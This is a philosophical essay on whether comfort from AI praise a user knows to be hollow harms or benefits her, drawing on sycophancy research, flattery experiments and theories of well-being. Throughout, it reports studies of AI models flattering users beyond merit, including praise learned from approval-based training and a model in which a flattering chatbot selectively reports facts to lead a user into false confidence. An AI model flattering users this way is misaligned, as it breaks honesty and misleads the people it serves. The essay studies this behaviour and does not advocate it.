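# Is comfort from praise the user knows is hollow a harm or a benefit?

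## The case and the terms: hollow praise, comfort, harm and benefit

AI assistants such as ChatGPT readily praise the work that people show them. Some people ask for this praise and find it comforting even though they know it is no evidence that the work is good. Philosophers disagree about whether such comfort makes a person's life go better, and companies that build assistants must decide whether their products should provide it. Hollow praise is praise that the speaker would have given no matter how good or bad the thing praised was. A knowing recipient is someone who knows that the praise is hollow when they receive it.

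Suppose a woman has written a chapter of a novel. She rereads it, thinks it's weak, and types to an assistant, "I know it isn't good. Tell me it's wonderful, no notes tonight." The assistant tells her it's wonderful, and she feels better.

In the simplest version, no decision depends on the exchange. She goes to bed, and at the weekend she returns to the chapter with the same low opinion of it. In the second version, she sends the same message the night before she decides whether to leave her job to write. In the third, there is no decision about her job, but she makes the same request every night for a year. In the last version, the user is a man who has also written a chapter but has seen only a general warning that the system flatters. He pastes in his chapter without asking for anything and reads that it is wonderful.

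People like the novelist exist. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025. Many users had noticed the flattery and were annoyed by it, but others, often people who were isolated or going through a bad time, had noticed it and wanted it. One user who liked a lot of affirmation believed that this preference helped explain why others got irritatingly flattering replies. By a rough count of emotional vocabulary, approving and worried discussions each made up just under a tenth of the material. According to Windows Central, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that users had begged for ChatGPT's old "yes man" version back, some explaining that "I never had a parent tell me I was doing a good job."

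### Three grades of knowledge

"She knows it's only flattery" can mean that she knows the assistant tends to flatter, that she knows this compliment is hollow, or that she knows she asked for it herself. She can know any one of these without knowing the others.

The man with the warning has only the first, which gives him at most a probability that the praise is hollow. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured how often language models praised simulated users more than the quality of the contribution and the user's expected ability warranted. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from early 2026, the rate ranged from 0.3 percent of replies on chemistry questions to 41.9 percent on moral reasoning. The notice "this assistant may flatter" applies to both. He can discount the compliment and still hope it is true, so he is not a knowing recipient.

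Someone can learn that a compliment they didn't ask for is hollow. Noshin and colleagues describe a Reddit user building a startup who gave ChatGPT deliberately weak business ideas. It backed every one, so its approval of the user's real ideas was no longer informative. Conversely, a user might set a standing instruction in March to "be encouraging", forget about it, and take the praise at face value in August. Some cases fall in between, because people can prompt praise without asking for it. When Vennemeyer and colleagues added "What do you think?" to otherwise identical messages, the share of replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with excessive praise rose from 7.1 to 15.2 percent.

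The novelist has all three pieces of knowledge, and she can be sure of the second because of the third. She wrote the sentence that produced the praise, so she can explain the praise without reference to the chapter. Another Reddit user had believed ChatGPT's enthusiasm for a project, and gave the project up after finding out that the system was built to please. That loss depended on a false belief, and the novelist has none on the single evening.

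### Hollow praise and its neighbors

Whether praise is hollow depends on how it came about, not on whether it is accurate. If the chapter were superb, "it's wonderful", said on request, would be true and still hollow. The novelist therefore learns nothing from the compliment about how good the chapter is, and her own low opinion of it may be wrong.

Praise can also be more or less hollow. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's replies by how much praise the situation warranted. From the lowest tenth to the highest, warranted praise rose nearly two-hundredfold on their scale, while the model's actual praise rose only about fourfold. Unrequested praise from such a model therefore carries some information about merit, though much less than its wording suggests, while praise that the novelist has dictated carries none.

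Several things resemble hollow praise. Encouragement is talk meant to keep someone going, and it can be hollow or true, as "the dialogue in the second scene works, and you can fix the rest" may be true. Tact is care over which true things to say, and when and how to say them. A white lie is a falsehood told for the hearer's sake and meant to be believed, whereas nobody expects the novelist to believe the hollow praise. Empathy is a response to her feelings and involves no judgment of the chapter. Sycophancy is an AI system's standing tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users more than is warranted, and hollow praise is one result.

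People do not distinguish sycophancy from empathy very well. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, had 877 people rate conversations between a chatbot and a user, and found that chatbots rated as more sycophantic also tended to seem more empathetic to readers.

Researchers do not agree on the boundaries of sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, call it a "fragmented construct". Dictionaries define a sycophant as someone who flatters the powerful to get something. An AI assistant has no such motive, so Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, treat AI sycophancy as a by-product of training data and design choices. The most precise test comes from Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, who call a response sycophantic only if the user gives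 a cue (a belief, a preference, a self-image), the model shifts toward it, and the shift compromises accuracy, independent judgment or appropriate correction. To check the last condition, they ask whether a knowledgeable and honest advisor would have said something materially different.

The novelist's case doesn't fit this test neatly. She gives two conflicting cues, a belief that the chapter is weak and a wish to hear that it is wonderful, and the assistant goes along with the wish. Without these cues, an honest advisor would certainly have said something else. But his correction would have been that the chapter is not good, which she already believes. Whether the praise she asked for counts as sycophancy therefore depends on what makes a correction "appropriate", which is close to the question of what the assistant owes her.

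### How training on approval produces sycophancy

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further by scoring its replies and making replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Much of the scoring is based on human approval. Raters choose between two replies, or users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training then strengthens it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the exact condition under which this happens. When the training pressure is light, agreement with users' false beliefs grows roughly in proportion to the covariance between agreeing and scoring well, measured across the replies the model would have given before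 this training. The paper also reports a test in which users' questions suggested a wrong answer, and public reward models scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this reward probably helped make the model so sycophantic that the company began withdrawing the update three days later.

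This account may overstate how strongly people prefer agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human choices between replies. People chose the more validating reply more often, but the margin was 10.6 percentage points in one collection and only 1.5 in another, and it was often widest where the user was right. Approval is also only one of several causes of sycophancy. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points. Approval may not be the largest cause in an assistant that remembers its users.

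This history matters a great deal for the man with the warning because it explains why he received praise he never asked for. It matters much less for the novelist, because even an assistant that had no sycophantic tendency and judged every chapter perfectly would give her hollow praise if it did what she asked. Better training could prevent the man's unrequested praise without settling whether the praise the novelist requested is good for her.

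### Worse off than what?

Well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes it as what is "non-instrumentally or ultimately good for a person". Something has intrinsic value for a person if it is good for her in itself, and instrumental value if it is good for her through its effects. The novelist's comfort may be good in itself, while the sleep it brings is good mainly for what she can do the next day. A comfort that is good in itself could still have bad effects if it tipped her toward resigning.

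Eggleston (2025) defends the usual account of harm in *Some Acts Really Harm*. On this account, an act harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would have been had nobody performed it, and benefits her if it leaves her better off. Her condition before the act doesn't matter. A doctor who slows a dying patient's decline benefits him even though he feels worse after the treatment than before. Similarly, the praise may have helped the novelist even if she is gloomier at midnight than she was at eight.

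The words "had nobody performed it" cause the difficulty. The philosopher Alastair Norcross, whom Eggleston is answering, gives the example of a father who leaves his son half the estate in his will. The son would have received everything if his father had written no will, and nothing if his father had given him what he deserved. Norcross thinks that whether the will harmed the son depends on which alternative the speakers have in mind, and that there is no further fact about whether it did. Eggleston objects that a speaker could then truly call an act a harm one day and truly deny it the next, even though none of the facts had changed.

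The assistant's reply raises the same difficulty, because the assistant could have done at least three other things.

If it had said nothing about the chapter, she would have gone to bed with the same low opinion and no comfort. So the praise leaves her better off for that one evening, provided that comfort has any value.

It could have answered with candor, meaning its actual assessment, including the unwelcome parts. The praise spared her a list of faults on a night when she had asked not to hear one. But it also left her without an explanation, since she knows that the chapter is weak but may not know why. This matters little on the single evening, because she can ask for the notes tomorrow, but on the night before the decision about her job, tomorrow may be too late. The man with the warning loses even more, because he has no settled low opinion of his own to weigh against the praise.

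It could also have offered true encouragement by telling her what works in the chapter. If that would have comforted her nearly as well, the praise was the worse choice even with nothing at stake. If she would have heard it as disguised editorial notes, the praise may have been better. So the same compliment can be a benefit compared with silence and a harm compared with true encouragement.

Because the requests continue for a year, we can compare praise with silence on a single night or over the whole year. Praise may be better for her than silence on each night, but a year of it may still leave her worse off than a year without it if some small harm builds up from night to night.

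Two disputes among philosophers bear on these comparisons. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) discusses the complaint that the usual account counts too many things as harm. For example, Robin is worse off when Batman does not buy him golf clubs, but Batman has not harmed him. An assistant that withholds its notes from the novelist, or one that refuses her the praise, may likewise have only failed to benefit her. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) summarizes Adam Wingårdh's more basic objection that, in most ordinary cases of harm, it is neither true nor untrue that the victim would have been better off otherwise. A language model draws each reply from a range of possible ones, so there may be no single thing that the assistant would have said instead.

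Stating the alternative explicitly avoids much of this problem. "Better for her than silence, worse for her than true encouragement" can be true whichever alternative a speaker has in mind and whatever the assistant would otherwise have said. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* similarly recommends, for harm in general, that judgments about an act foreground the relevant alternatives.

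Philosophers usually sort theories of what makes a person's life better or worse into three families. According to hedonism, only pleasure and displeasure are intrinsically good or bad for a person. A hedonist will ask how the evening, and whatever follows from it, feels to the novelist. On desire-satisfaction theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. The novelist wants to hear that the chapter is wonderful and presumably also wants it to be wonderful, so a defender of these theories will ask which of her wants the praise meets. On objective-list theories, some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. A defender of these theories will ask whether the praise gives her any of these goods or deprives her of any.

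## Why praise can please someone who does not believe it

Under all three kinds of theory, we have to judge the novelist's comfort, and it isn't obvious why she feels any. Praise normally pleases people because it suggests that they have done well. The novelist knows that hers shows only that she asked for it, yet it still pleases her. The reason matters because, if part of her believes the compliment, her comfort rests on a mistake that could affect her decision about her job. If she is enjoying something else, such as the kindness of the words, she need not be mistaken about anything.

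### Being praised and deserving praise

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Adam Smith distinguishes the desire for praise from the desire to be praiseworthy, which means deserving praise even if nobody gives it. Ordinary praise satisfies both. Smith thinks the desire to be praiseworthy is stronger in any well-formed mind, and that much of our pleasure in praise comes from it. Other people's approval confirms our good opinion of ourselves. Approval that can't do this gives little pleasure, however sincere the admirer. Smith suggests that a woman who wears make-up ought to get no joy from compliments on her complexion, because they should remind her of what people would think of her real one.

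Smith admits that some people enjoy praise they know they haven't earned, but he says that only the most "frivolous and superficial of mankind" can be much delighted by it. He attributes their pleasure to an "illusion of the imagination". A liar who impresses a dinner party with invented adventures knows he is lying, but he looks at himself through his audience's eyes and admires what he sees.

The novelist's pleasure is harder to explain than the liar's. The liar's audience does admire him, if only by mistake. Nobody admires the novelist's chapter, so she would have to imagine both an admirer and the admirer's opinion.

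Smith thinks little of praise that its recipient disbelieves, yet he also observes that blame a man knows to be false can hurt him badly, even if he is unusually steady. His example is Calas, whom the authorities in Toulouse executed for murdering his son, though he was innocent. With his last breath, Calas seemed to deplore the disgrace more than the cruelty. Smith's main explanation is that pain is sharper than pleasure. If so, false blame and false praise differ in degree, and a verdict can move someone who is certain it is wrong. Calas, however, faced people who really believed him guilty.

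Eylon and Heyd (2008) argue in *Flattery* that flattery works only if the recipient takes it for an honest compliment. A flatterer typically exaggerates someone's qualities or record to win their favor. Eylon and Heyd compare this with bribery. A gold coin keeps its value when used as a bribe, but a compliment used as flattery is counterfeit even if it happens to be true, because the flatterer might just as well have said something false. Hollow praise is uninformative for much the same reason.

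They acknowledge that some people enjoy flattery they see through. They call these cases parasitic because the pleasure depends on something genuine that accompanies the flattery. A ruler may be pleased that a courtier needs him enough to bother flattering him. They quote George Bernard Shaw's line that "What really flatters a man is that you think him worth flattering." Or the recipient may detect some honest admiration in the exaggeration.

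Neither source of pleasure is much use to the novelist. An assistant that will praise anyone on request has not singled her out as worth flattering, and a compliment she dictated herself contains no honest admiration of the chapter. So either she is enjoying something that Eylon and Heyd left out, or she does not disbelieve the praise as completely as she thinks. They take self-deception very seriously. People suppress their doubts about an admirer's motives, they write, and King Lear should have known better than to accept his daughters' flattery, "and perhaps even does". (They also think that enjoying such praise shows a lack of self-respect, which is a charge against the pleasure and not an explanation of it.)

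### Four explanations

Praise may please people automatically, producing a warm feeling before they have judged whether it is sincere. If so, knowing that praise is hollow should lower people's considered opinion of whoever gave it but leave that first feeling in place. The feeling should show most clearly when people answer quickly or are distracted, and it shouldn't depend much on whether the praise comes from a friend, a machine or a printed card.

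The novelist may instead be enjoying the attention. The assistant answered her promptly and warmly, and the word "wonderful" may add very little to that. If so, an equally warm reply without praise would comfort her nearly as well. People who stop trusting a flatterer's judgment would also still feel cared for, unless they come to feel that nobody is behind the attention.

A third possibility is that the pleasure comes from imagination, for which Smith's liar is a useful model. People cry at films without believing that anyone has died. The novelist may likewise picture an enthusiastic reader for a minute and feel some of what she would feel if that reader existed. If so, her mood should improve without changing her estimate of the chapter or the amount she would bet on a publisher taking it. People who set up the make-believe themselves should also get more out of it than people who have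 it thrust on them.

The novelist may also half-believe the praise. She sincerely says it is worthless as evidence, but part of her counts it as evidence anyway. If so, hollow praise should raise her opinion of her work and affect what she does next, including whether she resigns. It should have the strongest effect on people who badly need to hear it.

These accounts can all be true of the same person at the same time, so an experiment is unlikely to rule out all but one. The most informative experiment would test whether disbelieved praise changes people's opinion of themselves or only their mood. Their opinion should change if they half-believe the praise, but not if they only imagine that it is true.

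### Computers that praise at random

In the best-known experiment, *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), only 41 people played a guessing game with a computer. The player thought of an animal, and the computer asked yes-or-no questions and then guessed. When it guessed wrong, the player wrote a new question for it to use next time, and the computer responded with either praise or a generic message. The experimenters told some of the praised players that the praise was based on what they had written, and told others that it was unrelated to their performance.

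Players who knew that the compliments meant nothing still reported a better mood than players who got generic feedback. They also thought more highly of the computer and of their own performance. Their answers were similar to those of players who believed the praise was real. Nass and Yen, in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, add that people considered the flattering computer as smart as the accurate one, although the experimenters had told them it could not evaluate anything.

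If the players half-believed the praise, we would expect them to rate their own performance higher, as they did. This isn't conclusive, because people in a good mood tend to rate many things more generously. The researchers saw no obvious difference between random and genuine praise, but with roughly fourteen players in each group, the experiment can't establish that random praise works as well.

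Later experiments with the same game gave mixed results. Johnson, Gardner and Wiles repeated it in 2004, and *The Media Equation and team formation* (Johnson and Gardner, 2007) reports that flattery worked on experienced computer users but not on inexperienced ones. Most people in the researchers' informal survey had expected the reverse, reasoning that experienced users would be more aware that they were dealing with a machine. Johnson and Gardner explain the result as "mindlessness", meaning that practiced users act automatically, and the computer's words and turn-taking trigger the responses they would give to a person. They reject the idea that users really think the computer is human, because participants firmly deny it. They also doubt that users are responding to the programmer behind the computer, because people behave differently when they think they are dealing with a programmer.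 Johnson and Gardner concede that there is very little evidence for the link with experience.

The experienced users in that study also tended to believe that the computer's statements were true. This makes it harder to separate an automatic reaction from half-belief, because it seems that people reacting automatically may form a belief along with the warm feeling.

Miura and Nittono, in *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*, found what looks more like comfort without belief. They ran the guessing game at Hiroshima University, told every player that the computer's comments were random, and analyzed the answers of 50 students. Over twelve rounds, some students received ten compliments and two criticisms, some received the reverse, and some received no comments. The complimented students were calmer, averaging 8.59 on a scale from 3 to 12, against 7.25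 for students who got no comments. The compliments did not reliably raise their self-esteem or their liking for the computer. They rated their own performance at 4.51 out of 10 on average, against 4.19 without comments, a difference too small to mean much in a sample of this size.

At the end, the experimenters asked how far the comments had reflected the player's performance. The average answer was 4.92 out of 10. This could mean that people who had been told the comments were random still half-believed them, but some students may just have been confused by the question, since those who had seen no comments gave almost the same answer (4.60) as those who had been complimented (4.71).

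Random criticism made the computer clearly less likable, while random compliments did not change how likable it was, an asymmetry Smith might have expected. Praise that people disbelieve evidently doesn't please everybody. In a separate quiz game with more effusive compliments, some of Miura and Nittono's players found the comments hard to believe or annoying, and the researchers suspect that players took them for sarcasm.

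If the warm feeling is automatic and the doubt comes afterwards, keeping people busy should weaken the doubt. Lee tested this in *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers?* (2010). People found a flattering computer more socially attractive than one that made generic comments, but they also became more suspicious of its claims and more likely to dismiss its answers. The suspicion disappeared when they had a second task to do at the same time. Lee also found, in *The More Humanlike, The Better?* (2010), that a recorded human voice did not strengthen the effects of flattery compared with a synthetic one. This counts slightly against the idea that people enjoy a computer's flattery because it feels like a person's attention.

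This line of research deserves some caution. *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) reported that people are polite to computers, as they are to one another. But when other researchers tested the idea again in 2020 with a different design, their data did not support it.

### The department-store leaflet

The marketing researchers Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta showed people a leaflet from a new department store that praised its readers' sense of style. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, readers overwhelmingly saw it as flattery meant to sell them clothes.

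In one experiment, some readers had five seconds to answer each question about the leaflet and the store, while others had no time limit. The hurried readers rated both the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favorably, according to HKUST (2010), a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, where Chan and Sengupta worked. They infer that readers had two attitudes at once, an automatic, favorable one that appeared under time pressure and a considered one that took account of the store's motive.

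Another experiment offered readers a choice between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store that hadn't flattered them. Of those who chose immediately, 54 percent took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80 percent of those who came back to choose three days later. The researchers attribute the difference to the considered attitude becoming harder to recall, so that the automatic one guided the choice. Forgetting would produce the same figures, since a reader might remember liking the store but forget why she had discounted the leaflet. Either explanation is a worry for the novelist, because a good feeling about the chapter could outlast her memory of having ordered the compliment.

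In a third experiment, readers learned about the store's drawbacks, such as its high prices and narrow range. Their considered opinion of the store fell, but their automatic one did not. In the same experiment, the flattery did not affect readers who had first written about a trait they valued in themselves. Scientific American reports that readers who had first written about something they wanted to change about their personality responded more strongly than usual. The novelist resembles these self-critical readers because she has just reread a chapter she thinks is weak.

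The store gives every customer the same printed leaflet, so a reader can hardly be pleased that the store noticed her or thought her worth flattering. The most natural explanation of the leaflet's effect is therefore an automatic reaction, though a reader who wants to think well of her taste may also partly believe the compliment.

The result also counts against Eylon and Heyd's claim that flattery works only on people who believe it. The leaflet won favor for the store from readers who had seen through it. According to Chan and Sengupta's abstract, which the American Marketing Association reprints in *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, the favorable first reaction "continues to coexist" with the discounted one. The readers had stated their doubts openly, which weakens any reply from Eylon and Heyd that they had suppressed them. The result fits Smith's account a little better. On reflection,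 most readers discounted the praise, as his wise man would, but their quick answers resembled those of the frivolous. These were ordinary readers. In one experiment they were 55 students, according to HKUST's *The Business of Emotion*.

Liking a shop is different from feeling comforted. But the same mixed reaction also appears with AI systems. *When Flattery Backfires* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with 167 people, an AI sales assistant seemed warmer but less authentic to customers when it flattered them.

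### Warning labels on a flattering chatbot

In the largest experiment, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,800 people online (2,610 were analyzed) who had been in a dispute, for example over excluding someone or interfering in somebody else's business. Each person discussed the dispute with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, so its validation was hollow in the sense at issue here.

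The groups differed only in the banner above the chat. One group saw no banner. A second saw a notice that the chatbot was an AI and not a human. A third saw the sycophancy warning: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. Both sycophancy warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their sense that it was objective and their interest in using it again. The largest of these effects was a drop of 0.18 in moral trust, measured as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The warning that mentioned harm also lowered the perceived quality of the replies. But no banner reliably reduced people's feeling of being understood, validated, affirmed, seen,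 accepted and cared for.

The researchers then asked people how far they thought they had been in the right, and how willing they were to apologize, make amends or change something about themselves. They had decided in advance that a warning would count as having no meaningful effect if the whole 95 percent interval for any improvement lay below *d* = 0.15, and as having worked if the interval excluded zero. If neither condition was met, the result would be inconclusive. In the table, a positive number means that the banner made people less sure they were right or more willing to repair the conflict.

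| Banner | Outcome | Improvement in *d* (95% interval) | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI notice | Less sure of being right | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.15) | On the boundary |
| Sycophancy warning | Less sure of being right | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.19) | Inconclusive |
| Warning plus harms | Less sure of being right | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) | Inconclusive |
| AI notice | More willing to repair | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | No meaningful effect |
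| Sycophancy warning | More willing to repair | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | Inconclusive |
| Warning plus harms | More willing to repair | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) | No meaningful effect |

None of the six comparisons shows that a banner worked. Only two clearly support the claim that it had no meaningful effect, and neither concerns people's belief that they were right. For that belief, the results for both sycophancy warnings are compatible with no effect and with an effect as large as the one on trust. The estimates of 0.08 and 0.09 are not much smaller than the 0.11 drop in perceived objectivity, which counted as a reliable effect. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its evidence. A more accurate title would be "Warnings reliably lowered trust, and may or may not have lowered influence."

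The label experiment also had no group that talked to a chatbot without the sycophantic instructions. Earlier experiments had found that people who talk to a sycophantic chatbot are less willing to repair a conflict than people who talk to a non-sycophantic one. Without that comparison group, the label experiment can show how much difference the banners made but cannot show what share of the earlier effect remained.

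Ibrahim and colleagues offer three reasons why a warning might change what people think of a chatbot without reducing its influence on them. The influence may come from feeling understood, which the warnings did not affect. People may accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them. Or the warning may give them a false sense of understanding the system, so that they rely on it more. The last two reasons apply to someone like the man who has seen a general notice, but not to the novelist, who has no doubt that the compliment she received is hollow. The first, which is the same as the attention account, might well apply to her.

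A 2024 paper by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, seems to contradict this. Ibrahim and colleagues took their questions about feeling understood from that paper, but in the conflict experiment an AI label had no such effect. Perhaps the people without a banner already assumed they were talking to a machine, so the label would have added nothing new. If so, both results could hold. Learning that there is no person replying would reduce the feeling of being heard, and learning that the machine is a flatterer would reduce it only a little more. The novelist has known from the start that she is talking to a machine, so she has already lost whatever that knowledge takes away.

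### How a perfect reasoner can be misled

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows with a mathematical model that a warned person can be misled even if they reason well. So the people in the label experiment did not necessarily fail to apply the warning they had read.

In the model, a user wants to know which of two claims is true and starts out undecided. In each round she states an opinion, choosing each claim with the probability she currently gives it. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 3/5 chance of pointing toward the truth. With probability π it then flatters her by reporting whatever would most strengthen the opinion she just stated, making something up if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it honestly. She then updates her belief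 by Bayes' rule, the formula for how much new evidence should change a probability.

A naive user assumes that every report is honest, so each one multiplies her odds by 1.5, the ratio of 3/5 to 2/5. Twelve more reports for the wrong side than for the right one are enough to make her 99 percent sure of something false. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of flattery, and found that this almost never happened with an honest chatbot but happened half the time with one that always flattered.

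The informed user has been warned about the flattery. She knows how it works but not how often it happens, so she has to estimate that rate, π, from the conversation while also working out which claim is true. She goes wrong much less often than the naive user. Still, when the chatbot flatters between 10 and 50 percent of the time, she reaches 99 percent confidence in the falsehood significantly more often than she does with an honest chatbot. A run of agreeable replies could mean that the chatbot is flattering her or that she is right, and sometimes the evidence favors the wrong explanation. From 60 percent upward the danger declines, because she can more easily tell that a chatbot which agrees so often is flattering her. Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence doesn't solve the problem. A flatterer that selects among true facts misleads the informed user more than one that makes facts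 up, probably because it is harder to detect.

By the same arithmetic, praise should slightly encourage the man with the warning but should not change the novelist's opinion of her chapter. Suppose an honest assistant would call a good chapter wonderful with probability 0.6 and a weak one with probability 0.4, while a flattering assistant praises everything. If the man thinks his assistant is equally likely to be either kind, he should expect praise with probability 0.8 if his chapter is good and 0.7 if it is weak. When he receives it, he should multiply his odds that the chapter is good by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. The novelist dictated her compliment, so she was certain to receive it whatever the chapter was like, and her ratio is exactly 1.

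So warned people who respond to praise may not be half-believing something that conflicts with what they know. A banner that says the chatbot "may" validate them leaves open the possibility that the praise is true, and they may be giving it some weight. That explanation doesn't apply to the novelist, who dictated the praise herself, so if her opinion of the chapter goes up, she half-believes it. She is also protected only from the praise she dictated. If she asks for an honest opinion and the assistant keeps flattering her, she is in the same position as the man.

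### People who ask for the praise

Nobody in these experiments asked for the praise. An experimenter told Fogg and Nass's players and the students in Hiroshima that it was random. Chan and Sengupta's readers could see the motive themselves, and the people in the label experiment had only a general warning. The evidence therefore supports an automatic reaction mainly in people who had not asked for praise. The imagination account gives the most weight to the novelist's request, but none of these studies tested that account directly.

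Asking for praise could strengthen or weaken its effect on the user. She has just typed the request, so she cannot easily overlook why she is being complimented, and she should be less likely to half-believe the compliment than someone who was told once that the comments were random. Asking may also remove the surprise and make the words less pleasing. But she has chosen what to hear and when, and she has agreed to play along. If her pleasure resembles the pleasure of fiction, she may get more comfort than any of the players did, with less effect on her judgment.

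A fairly simple experiment could separate these possibilities. Each writer would submit a page. Some would ask an assistant for unconditional praise, some would receive the same words with a note that they were automatic, and some would receive an equally warm reply that did not mention the page's quality. The experimenters would record the writers' moods, then let them bet money on the score a blind reader would give their page. They would need to repeat the bet a few days later, because the coupon result suggests that a compliment people discount today may influence them more once they stop thinking about its source.

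## What hedonism says: a pleasure without a deception

A hedonist can argue that the novelist's comfort benefits her because it is pleasant, and only pleasure is good in itself for the person who feels it. The comfort therefore makes her better off, unless it later deprives her of more pleasure than it gives her now. Crisp (2003), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, adds that pleasant experiences are good for people because they are pleasant, not because they satisfy a desire. So comfort from a compliment she ordered is just as good for her in itself as equally pleasant comfort from an editor's sincere letter.

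The Hiroshima experiment gives some evidence that hollow praise can comfort people who know it is hollow, but we can only learn what harm the comfort does later by measuring it. Philosophers mostly attack hedonism's claim that only pleasure is good in itself. Their two best-known arguments are stories about people who are happy but badly deceived. The novelist isn't deceived, so it is unclear how much of either argument applies to her.

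### The machine and the businessman

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines a tank in which scientists stimulate a person's brain so that she feels as if she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses her experiences in advance, and once inside, she believes it is all really happening. If only experiences mattered, plugging in for life would be an excellent choice. Nozick thinks we would refuse for three reasons. We want to do things, not just to feel as if we were doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or witty. We also want contact with a reality that people did not make.

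When Nozick returned to the experience machine in 1989, he put more weight on truth. He asked what we would wish for our children, and described a life in which they take pride in their art while critics and friends only pretend to admire it and "snicker behind their backs". Few parents would call this a wonderful life, however good it felt. Someone living it wants the admiration to be real, and enjoys it only because he thinks it is.

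The philosopher Shelly Kagan tells a similar story about a businessman. In the version in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (Petersen, 2008), the man dies believing that his family loves him, his community respects him and his company is thriving. In fact, his wife cheated on him, his children were nice to him so that they could borrow the car, and his neighbors pretended to respect him because they wanted his donations. His partner was embezzling from the company, which will soon be bankrupt. A hedonist seems forced to say that this man's life went very well for him.

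### What remains when nobody is deceived

The novelist knows that the praise is hollow, so if something is wrong with her comfort, it isn't that she has been deceived. Nobody is laughing at her, and she has nothing unpleasant to find out later. Nozick's machine has to make people forget that they plugged in, because he assumes that knowing where their pleasures came from would ruin them. The novelist remembers typing her request, and she feels better anyway.

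The wish to do and be something, by contrast, doesn't depend on deception. A person who entered the tank with her memory intact would not be deceived, but she still would not be writing a novel. The New Statesman (2025) quotes Crisp's summary of Nozick's view, that for a good life "you have to be in contact with reality", and gives writing a novel as its own example of something we value doing. The novelist presumably wants to write a good chapter and to be someone who can, and hollow praise gives her neither.

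A single evening of praise doesn't take either away, though. She has written a real chapter, she will go back to it at the weekend, and withholding the praise would not have improved it. Nozick objects to spending a whole life on the machine, but allows that its pleasures might be "quite acceptable in limited doses". His objection applies much more strongly to the year of nightly requests, if asking for praise gradually replaces writing. She would then feel like a successful novelist while writing less.

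A hedonist can also ask whether achievement is good for someone who doesn't enjoy it. Crisp describes three lives. P writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and enjoys it all. Q spends her life in a machine that replays P's experiences. R does everything P does but enjoys none of it. Most people recoil from the idea that Q is as well off as P, and Crisp admits this is a problem for hedonism. But it is also hard to say what R gets out of her life. Crisp suggests that we prize accomplishment partly because pursuing it tends to be enjoyable, and partly because early human groups rewarded successful hunters with food and esteem.

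R's life shows at most that achievement without enjoyment has no value for the person. Achievement and enjoyment together might still be worth more than enjoyment alone. Derek Parfit suggested a view of this kind, on which enjoying worthwhile things is good for a person, but pleasure in just anything is not, and neither is joyless knowledge. Crisp replies that if accomplishment can add value alongside enjoyment, it ought to be able to add value by itself. It is reasonable to ask for an explanation, but Crisp's reply doesn't refute Parfit, because many things have value only in combination.

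### Whether the businessman is a fair test

Weijers (2017) argues in *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?* that we can't use Kagan's story to judge whether hedonism is true. The story has us compare the businessman with another man whose life felt exactly the same but who was right about everything. The second man has all of the first man's pleasure plus a "freebie", the absence of deception. No reasonable person is completely certain of hedonism, so everyone should choose the second life in case truth matters. Choosing it means giving up no pleasure, so the choice is almost no evidence about what is valuable.

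Weijers reverses the test to show its flaw. Suppose someone holds that only truth, beauty, friendship and the appreciation of them are good for people. If she were offered two lives equally rich in these, one happy throughout and one sad, she should obviously take the happy one, but this wouldn't prove her theory false. Weijers (2018), in *The freebie problem*, adds that if philosophers accepted such comparisons as evidence, they would end up as pluralists about every question of value. The experience machine doesn't have this flaw, because it offers extra pleasure in exchange for reality.

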